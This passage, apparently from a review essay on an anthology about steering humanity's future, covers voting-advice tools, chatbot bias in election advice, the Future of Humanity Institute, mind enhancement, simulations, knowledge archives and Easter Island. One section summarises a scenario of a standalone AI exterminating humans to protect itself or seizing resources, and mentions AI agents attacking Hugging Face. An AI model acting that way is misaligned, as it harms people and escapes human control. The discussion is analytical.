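The effect of first place also has a worrying side. When two parties match a voter's views almost equally well, the extra votes for the one listed first come from the ranking itself. Anyone who can push a party from second place to first can therefore win it votes. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Candidates can misreport their positions, designers can change the formula, and question writers decide which disagreements count. Research with data from the Swiss site Smartvote found that seemingly small choices of this kind can substantially change the recommendations.

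Hossenfelder expects science to settle disagreements between information providers over time. Science can settle how much gas a greenhouse burns, but not how many jobs are worth a ton of carbon dioxide. Many of the necessary forecasts may also be impossible. Bolognesi asks why humanity's future should be easier to predict than the weather.

AI chatbots come closer to her ideal of an instant answer, but their advice is harder to check. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to rely on them for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots, according to the intergovernmental organization International IDEA. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the top match was one of the same two parties in more than 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot. Other parties almost never appeared, even when their positions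 matched the voter's perfectly.

A newer model did better in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), which gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans. Most of them would have voted closer to their own views by following its advice. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The formula is also imperfect, but anyone can inspect it, whereas Atkinson and Saproza call the model's biases "extremely difficult to trace". A priority map running on such a model could steer millions of people slightly in one direction without anyone intending it.

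People may also know the consequences of an action and still have a good reason to take it. A traveler who gives up a flight loses the whole trip and barely affects the climate. A priority map would show this conflict but not resolve it, while a tax or a treaty could change each person's incentives. Hossenfelder leaves such changes to institutions that learn from the maps, but says little about why a government or company would act on what it learned.

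### Did FHI have "next to no influence"?

Hossenfelder illustrates her theory with the Future of Humanity Institute. She writes that it "has next to no influence on the future of humanity" because it collects information without getting it to the people whose behavior has to change.

The charge was harsh but defensible at the time. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years. It had organized conferences on catastrophic risks and AI and helped start CSER in Cambridge, but it is hard to name a government or company that had changed its plans because of FHI.

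Three months later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of AI. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Jan Leike worked at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a now-standard method that trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. FHI's AI governance team became an independent center in 2021. That year the British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, at the UN General Assembly.

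FHI's influence inside Oxford was much weaker. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg concedes that FHI had put too little effort into university politics. According to Ough, the conflict forced FHI to abandon a plan to extend its COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world because accepting the money would have been too difficult.

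Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased, but Ough, a journalist, confirms much of it. Neither shows that FHI's work made humanity safer. FHI wrote in its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, that its research "helped change our conversation about the future", which is clearly true. It may even have hastened what it feared, since Altman and Elon Musk, both admirers of *Superintelligence*, went on to found OpenAI with others in 2015.

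Hossenfelder's sentence was already out of date when Springer printed it in 2016. FHI's record also counts against her theory, because FHI gained its influence through difficult books and a small number of well-placed readers, without needing to make anything effortless for most people.

### Better minds as a remedy for everything

Estep, a geneticist, and Hoekstra share Hossenfelder's premise that information takes a lot of effort to get and use. Hossenfelder wants to reduce that effort, while Estep and Hoekstra want to give people better brains. They use the word "mindware" for anything that thinks, whether a brain or a machine, and argue that improving it is the most efficient way to address every serious problem.

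Estep and Hoekstra's main evidence is how late science arrived. Human populations that separated at least 50,000 years ago can all do science, so the ability is probably at least that old. But modern science began only around 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, thousands of years after people started building pyramids and aqueducts. They infer that science doesn't come naturally to human minds. Religious persecution held it back, but they think people's attachment to convention was a deeper cause.

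Estep and Hoekstra explain this attachment by evolution. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses more than 20 percent of its energy. Working things out for oneself can also be slow or dangerous, so copying other people usually took less effort and risk. Food is now plentiful in much of the world and childbirth is safer, so the old limits on brain size and power matter much less, and Estep and Hoekstra see no reason to accept brains made for a simpler time. Education takes more than two decades and, in their view, does not raise the mind's upper limit. They would begin with research on mental illness and use what it teaches to improve healthy minds.

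The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Human brains did not change much in the 16th century, but people then produced modern science with the help of printing, scientific societies and better instruments. This suggests that institutions can greatly improve what existing minds achieve, which favors reforms like Khalil's and Norsen's.

A cause that all problems share is also not always the best one to attack. Oxygen contributes to every house fire, but people don't prevent house fires by removing it. Estep and Hoekstra call their strategy the most efficient without estimating its cost or how long it would take. If it relied on changing genes before birth, it would be no faster than education, because the children would need two decades to grow up.

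They also claim that mental health services improve social conditions but that better social conditions do not improve mental health. They cite a 2011 review by Crick Lund and colleagues, but Lund and colleagues called the evidence on reducing poverty inconclusive and noted that some programs had helped.

Later evidence contradicts the claim. In 2022 Joel McGuire and colleagues combined 45 studies of cash payments to poor people in low- and middle-income countries, with about 117,000 participants. The payments improved mental health and well-being slightly, by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, and the benefit was still measurable after about two years. But in 2023 Clara Wollburg and colleagues found that the reduction in depression and anxiety was no longer statistically significant two to nine years after payments ended. Still, poverty harms mental health, so "broken minds" cannot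 be the only root cause of "broken lives".

### Is the fear of AI a fear of human limits?

Estep and Hoekstra regard some AI systems as extensions of human minds, but they are more worried about "standalone" AI with goals of its own. In their scenario, such a system decides that humans are short-sighted, irrational and too aggressive, and exterminates them to protect itself. Its builders could give it a permanent bias in favor of humans or make it completely dependent on human caretakers, but Estep and Hoekstra argue that these constraints would have to be "perfectly inviolable", which would depend entirely on the designers' mental abilities. They consider the chance of catastrophe "substantially greater than zero" if the builders are careless.

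Estep and Hoekstra then argue that if the AI would be an excellent judge of risk, anyone who expects it to condemn humanity must believe that humans really are dangerous. They conclude that human limits are the more fundamental problem and that it is a mistake to work only on restraining AI.

This works only if the AI attacks people because of what it thinks of them. An AI system could also harm people by acquiring resources for an unrelated goal, as Dewey warns. It might take land and energy that people need without forming any opinion of human nature, so being wise and peaceful would not protect them. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need a view on whether humans are dangerous.

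Estep and Hoekstra are right that safety depends on the designers' abilities. But engineers make bridges safer with testing and wide safety margins as well as talent. Cleverer designers might also build a dangerous system sooner.

Their warning about copying the brain is stronger. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection favors some self-deception, because people who believe their own lies are less likely to give themselves away. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a "pervasive optimistic bias" that leads to harmful decisions. Estep and Hoekstra infer that an AI modeled on the brain would probably inherit such faults. If it could also improve itself, it might become more realistic before it did serious harm, but they say nobody can predict whether it would. Developers have since trained their leading models on human writing instead of copying the brain, but researchers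 have found human-like biases in those models too.

For the same reason, Estep and Hoekstra care about the order in which people improve mental traits. More short-term happiness without more foresight would resemble heroin addiction, and more intelligence without rationality or emotional stability could be just as dangerous. They would start with long-term rationality, which for them includes empathy and concern for the group as well as the ability to model the future. Most of the safety comes from the empathy, because better long-term planning alone would make a dictator or an AI with a harmful goal more dangerous.

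### Rickles and the future self

Rickles, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, thinks people treat their future selves as strangers. Someone who drinks too much leaves the hangover to a later self, and societies do the same with debts and environmental damage. People excuse themselves by thinking either that the future isn't real yet or that it is already fixed. Rickles answers with QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which a quantum state expresses what a person expects to experience, and a measurement is an action that helps to create its outcome. He hopes that people who saw themselves as creating the future would take more care of it. He says he is only showing that physics is compatible with this attitude, not defending QBism. The attitude doesn't need QBism, because even in a completely predictable universe, tonight's drinking causes tomorrow's hangover.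 A bigger problem is that the people who will suffer most from today's environmental damage may not have been born yet, so concern for one's own future self doesn't extend to them.

Rickles wants to train people to wait, and perhaps to alter the brain's reward system with drugs or other treatment. He relies on Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or get two by waiting 15 minutes. Mischel found that the children who waited longer tended to do better years later. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than 900 children and found that the link between waiting and school achievement at 15 was about half as strong as in Mischel's work. The link shrank by another two-thirds once they allowed for family background and early ability. Jessica Sperber and colleagues reported in 2024 that the test did not reliably predict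 how people were doing at 26. Rickles mentions that some children may not wait because they are used to an unreliable environment, and a small experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues in 2013 supports this. Children waited about 12 minutes if the adult had just kept a promise, and about three if the adult had just broken one.

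## Essays on whether the future can be predicted and how to survive a disaster

Bolognesi, a computer scientist in Pisa, doubts that humanity can know much about where its choices lead. Most of his essay is an imaginary conversation with a 19-year-old nephew about Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French priest who predicted that human minds would merge into one conscious whole. Bolognesi takes a possible measure of this merging from Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist who studies consciousness. It is the information that a system produces as a whole, beyond what its parts produce separately.

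Suppose two switches copy each other at every step. The present state of one switch gives no information about its own previous state, but the present states of both together determine both previous states. The pair therefore gives two bits of information about its past, while the switches taken separately give none. Such a measure might show how tightly a society is connected, but not where it is going, so Bolognesi uses simulation to study that.

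### Cellular automata and simulated societies

Cellular automata are among the simplest populations whose members interact. In the elementary kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. All the cells change together at each step, and a fixed rule gives every cell a new value that depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbors. Under Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of those three old values is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. If someone flips one cell in an empty row, the change spreads:

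| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 |
| 3 | 011101110 |
| 4 | 100000001 |

The disturbance spreads one cell further on each side at every step, but it is predictable. Starting from a single 1, Rule 22 produces a regular pattern. After 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two steps, the row contains only two 1s, one at each end of the pattern, so anyone can write down row 1,024 without working out the rows before it.

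The effects of a change are harder to predict in a crowded row. If someone flips a 0 to a 1 in the middle of the row, the effect on a nearby cell depends on the other two values that the rule counts for that cell. If both are 0, the flip changes the cell's next value from 0 to 1. If one of them is 1, the flip changes it from 1 to 0, and if both are 1, it stays the same. To follow the consequences, one needs all the surrounding values at every step, which usually means running the whole system. Bolognesi says there is no other way to learn what the most interesting automata do in the long run.

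Bolognesi argues that governments face the same problem, even though a law can reach millions of people and last for decades. Governments also react to one another, like cells at a higher level, and automata whose cells respond to a wider neighborhood and a longer past show much the same range of behavior as the simple ones.

The comparison has limits. Anyone can forecast that July in Rome will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the rain there on a particular day next year. Governments usually care about averages too, such as the death rate. They can also correct their mistakes, as in Hossenfelder's feedback loop. Bolognesi notes that people, unlike cells, can change their own rules.

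He finds some hope in the work of the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who replaced the row of cells with an irregular network of switches that follow different rules. A network of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ possible states, but under fairly loose conditions such networks settle into a tiny fraction of their states and stay there. Kauffman called this "order for free". If societies behave similarly, parts of their future may be predictable. Such societies may also be hard to steer, because a system that returns to its old pattern after a shock may do the same after a reform.

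Bolognesi's other hope is agent-based simulation, in which a programmer gives many simulated people simple rules and lets them interact. In economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households move when too few of their neighbors are of their own kind, and even mild preferences produce sharply segregated districts. In Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, agents gather sugar and spice on a 51-by-51 grid. Bolognesi wants to combine such models with data from social networks so that planners can anticipate problems and test solutions on a simulated humanity first.

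Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, but predicting what a real city will do is much harder. Individual lives are also hard to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 on a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts collected since a child's birth to predict how American families were doing when the child was 15. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

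Language models make more lifelike agents. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model answer a long social survey in each person's place. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated strongly with the real results (*r* = 0.85).

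Both studies concern how people answer questions now, whereas Bolognesi needs simulated people who trade, vote and quarrel for decades and produce roughly the same outcome as a real society. Small errors in each agent could spread through such a simulation, as the effect of a flipped cell spreads through a crowded row.

### Hanson's river

Robin Hanson, whose commended entry is not in the book, thinks the future is hard to see and harder to change. In *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares humanity to a swimmer clinging to a log in a wide, fast river at night, who hears rough water ahead. The swimmer should look for rocks and work out which places are within reach rather than wish for a different river.

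Hanson's reason is that people coordinate badly, and worse over long distances and times. There is no world government, and organizations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. People mostly respond to the world around them, so humanity will probably do little to steer its future. Its first task is therefore to foresee what will happen if it does nothing. Hanson thinks this is hard, but that deciding which direction to take is easy.

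The ozone layer fits this advice well. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Climate change fits badly, because scientists have warned about it for decades and governments still struggle to act together. Another entrant, Robert de Neufville, argued in an essay quoted on Searle's blog that avoiding nuclear war would be relatively easy if humanity were one person, but that each country would rather leave the sacrifices to others. Hanson's premise that coordination is weak therefore counts against his claim that seeing the danger is the hard part.

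Like Dewey, Hanson assumes that people can learn about a danger in time to avoid it, but foreseeing danger is hard. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments, contests that score people's predictions, are poorly suited to such dangers because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are difficult to find.

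A fellow entrant proposed a thought experiment on the forum page for Hanson's entry, *Look hard then steer slightly*, in which history is rewound to 1900 and the century runs again many times. If nearly every run led to a year 2000 with six billion people, cheap computers and almost no use of nuclear weapons in war, then steering made little difference. Of these outcomes, the one most likely to have turned out differently is the use of nuclear weapons.

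### Searle's small utopias

Searle emphasizes that the Cold War came close to nuclear war more than once. Humanity survived partly by luck, so he thinks its survival shows neither that it was bound to survive nor that it is bound to destroy itself.

Searle argues mainly against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops in a fixed direction whatever people want. He addresses the optimistic version because he considers it the stronger one. By almost any measure, from child mortality to income, life is far better than before the Industrial Revolution, and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, writes of what technology "wants". Searle accepts this record but says it is too short to prove a trend. Industrial civilization is little more than two centuries old and is the only technological civilization anyone has observed. Even farming societies cover only 5 to 10 percent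 of human history.

Determinism matters to Searle because it discourages people from choosing. Thomas More wrote *Utopia* to expose the faults of his own society, not to predict a future one. In the 19th century, utopias became forecasts of where history was going. The philosopher Karl Popper blamed utopian thinking since Plato for the violence of Nazism and Stalinism, but Searle blames the later belief that history has a known destination. He wants a return to More's kind of utopia.

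In 2014 he worried that people were putting AI to poor use. Computers that might have helped humanity plan for its survival were instead collecting details of private lives for mass surveillance, or dividing time into slices too short for humans to perceive. He also feared that AI and robots would break what remained of the link between better technology and a prosperous middle class.

Searle's remedy is to let small communities try out radically different ways of living. Almost all will fail, and he writes that "their failure is almost the point", because a village can take risks that a country can't. The larger society can then adopt whatever works, one piece at a time. In the 19th century, Robert Owen's communities tried to make capitalism humane, and others practiced racial equality while slavery was still legal. Searle complains that recent experiments come mainly from the political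 right and cover too narrow a range of ideas.

A small experiment can address only part of his worry over work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month, paid to 1,000 low-income Americans for three years, and reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The trial couldn't show what would happen to wages, prices and taxes if everyone got the money. Experiments of this size are even less help with surveillance or powerful AI, because a village that gives up a technology can still be affected by other people's use of it.

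### Niemeyer's knowledge repository

Niemeyer, an astrophysicist at the University of Göttingen, suspects that simulations of complex societies may always predict poorly. He therefore concentrates on preserving what humanity already knows, so that people can recover from a disaster even if they couldn't foresee it.

He warns of "digital amnesia". Much new knowledge exists only in digital form, and people need electricity and working machines to read it. Searle writes on his blog that losing a phone can now destroy a family's photographs, which once took a fire or a flood. Niemeyer thinks that a global power failure of more than a couple of weeks could cost humanity most of its scientific and cultural heritage. That seems too fast, since hard drives and magnetic tapes keep their data for years without power. The loss would become likely if the breakdown lasted until the equipment decayed and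 nobody could make more.

Niemeyer wants a repository that works like an atlas, letting readers zoom from an overview of a subject to the latest research. It should be useful long before any disaster. He says Wikipedia is broad but shallow, while online courses go deep into one subject at a time. He hopes choosing the contents would also start a debate about which knowledge everyone has a right to.

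Niemeyer sets three requirements. Semi-autonomy means AI helps add new findings and redraw the maps under human supervision, though people could start the project without AI. Accessibility means everyone can use the repository in normal times, whatever their country or income, and survivors can get into it starting from almost nothing. Robustness means the repository outlasts a long breakdown of power and industry. He expects that most existing data centers would fail within several months.

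To make the repository robust, Niemeyer arranges it in layers. The outermost layer might be a huge number of cheap solar-powered tablets with simple lessons on survival and basic technology, and directions to the next layer, perhaps a local data center. Survivors learn enough from each layer to open the next. Underground vaults at the core hold the most detailed knowledge, and survivors might need centuries to reach them. Niemeyer would also consider putting a copy on the Moon.

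An example with invented figures shows why he wants so many tablets. If there are four layers and each has an 80 percent chance of working when survivors need it, the chance of reaching the core is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With three independent copies of each layer, the chance that at least one copy works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and the chance of reaching the core rises to 97 percent. But a global disaster could easily destroy all three copies, so they should be of different kinds and kept in different places.

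Tablets are a doubtful first layer because their batteries wear out within years. Niemeyer says that survivors must be able to read and copy the data without computers or electricity, so printed manuals seem a better choice. His goals for the core also conflict, because he wants fast access to nearly all the data so that the maps can keep changing, but also vaults that survive for centuries without maintenance. Regularly copying the data onto a durable material would be a reasonable compromise.

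Several projects already do part of the job. The Internet Archive, which Niemeyer calls perhaps the closest thing to his repository, announced in 2025 that it had saved a trillion web pages. Germany keeps microfilm of its cultural heritage in an underground archive, the Barbarastollen. In 2020 the software platform GitHub put 21 terabytes of code on film in a former coal mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The free program Kiwix lets people read a downloaded copy of Wikipedia offline. The Arch Mission Foundation tried to put a library etched on thin sheets of nickel on the Moon, but the lander crashed in 2019.

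| Archive | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | Grows constantly and is free to use | Robustness, since it needs power and a network |
| Barbarastollen | Keeps film that people can read with light and a lens | Accessibility, and any automatic updating |
| GitHub's Arctic vault | Keeps code on film made to last for centuries | Accessibility, since survivors would have to get to Svalbard |
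| Kiwix | Runs offline on cheap devices | Robustness, since the devices wear out |

None of them leads a beginner step by step from first lessons to a deep archive, and that path is the best idea in Niemeyer's essay. AI could now help with this, because some language models are small enough to run on a laptop without an internet connection. But a survivor who got a wrong drug dose from one would have no easy way to discover the error.

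### Easter Island and the value of species

Mercati, a physicist then at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, thinks the disaster has already begun and that people are causing it. He compares the Earth with Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, whose people carved hundreds of giant stone statues called moai. In the version he takes from Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse*, the islanders cut down their last trees while making more statues than ever, then destroyed their society in a civil war. Mercati's modern moai include nuclear submarines and the financial industry. They cost a great deal, and he thinks they do little for humanity's survival.

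Mercati also repeats Diamond's list of twelve environmental problems: habitat destruction, soil loss, water shortages, overhunting, overfishing, introduced species, overpopulation, rising consumption per person, climate change, toxic pollution, energy shortages, and human use of all the plant growth that sunlight can support. He says that each will become critical within 50 years and could destroy civilization on its own. This is plausible for climate change, but it is hard to see how overhunting by itself could end an industrial civilization.

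The story of Easter Island's collapse has not held up well. Its supporters believe about 15,000 people lived there before a crash in the 1600s, and only 10 to 20 percent survived. A crash that large should show in the DNA of later generations, because they would all descend from a few survivors. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) looked for these traces in the remains of 15 islanders who were probably born after the supposed crash but before the disasters of the 1860s.

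They simulated many possible histories, with and without a crash in the 1600s, and compared the resulting genomes with the real ones. Histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the population survived did not fit. The best match was a history in which a small population grew steadily from the first settlement until the 1860s. The method does not give the number of inhabitants, and a milder decline is harder to exclude.

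A second study needs more caution because its population estimate uses ten times the garden area it reports. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) used satellite images to estimate that the island's rock gardens, where stones protected and fed the soil, covered only 0.76 square kilometers, or 76 hectares. It calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, against more than 16,000 in earlier work, but that calculation uses 760 hectares. With the smaller figure, the gardens would have fed at most about 390 people, so most of the food for the roughly 3,000 inhabitants must have come from other sources. The study still weakens the case for a huge population fed by rock gardens, but it doesn't show how many people the island could support.

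The documented catastrophe came after Europeans arrived. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then helped reduce the population to about 110. Marshall (2026), in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, adds that the palms were useless for building seagoing canoes, so the people who felled them were not destroying their means of escape. The island did lose all its native forest after Polynesians settled there, according to *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, and rats they brought probably contributed. But the islanders lived on without the forest, contrary to Mercati's warning.

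His more original argument, which does not depend on Easter Island, concerns settling other planets. Oil and metal ores are precious because they are hard to extract, but similar materials are common in space, while life from Earth probably exists nowhere else. Mercati expects that life on other planets would have a different chemistry and be useless or poisonous to humans, so settlers would choose lifeless planets and build ecosystems from scratch. He compares the Earth's 5 to 10 million species to the tools in a giant Swiss army knife. Nobody knows which species a new planet will require, so he argues that humanity should stop driving them to extinction.

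One objection is that settlers could take frozen seeds and genetic records, or make their food in factories. Mercati answers that species, including the bacteria in the human body, depend on one another in ways that biologists barely understand. He also thought that synthetic food and self-aware robots would require greater breakthroughs than reshaping a planet. AI has since advanced much faster than planetary engineering, so his guess about which technologies will come first looks weak. People already depend on other species for food, clean water and medicines, which is a less speculative reason to protect them than their possible use on distant planets.

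Mercati's boldest proposal is to give up livestock and eat only wild game. By his own figures, that would leave little meat. He cites an estimate that wild land mammals together weigh less than a tenth as much as humanity, which is less than 6 kilograms of wild animal for each 60-kilogram person. If everyone ate meat at the American rate of 377 grams a day, the world's wild land mammals would last about 16 days. However, Mercati expects people to eat far less meat and to restore the forests first.

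His model for a sustainable society is Tikopia, a tiny Pacific island that supported about 1,200 people for almost 3,000 years. The Tikopians turned most of their land into an orchard that resembles a rainforest, slaughtered their pigs and let their chiefs restrict fishing. They also limited their population through infanticide and ritual suicide. Today the chiefs allow only 1,115 people to live on the island. This is much gentler, but it works only because the others can live somewhere else.
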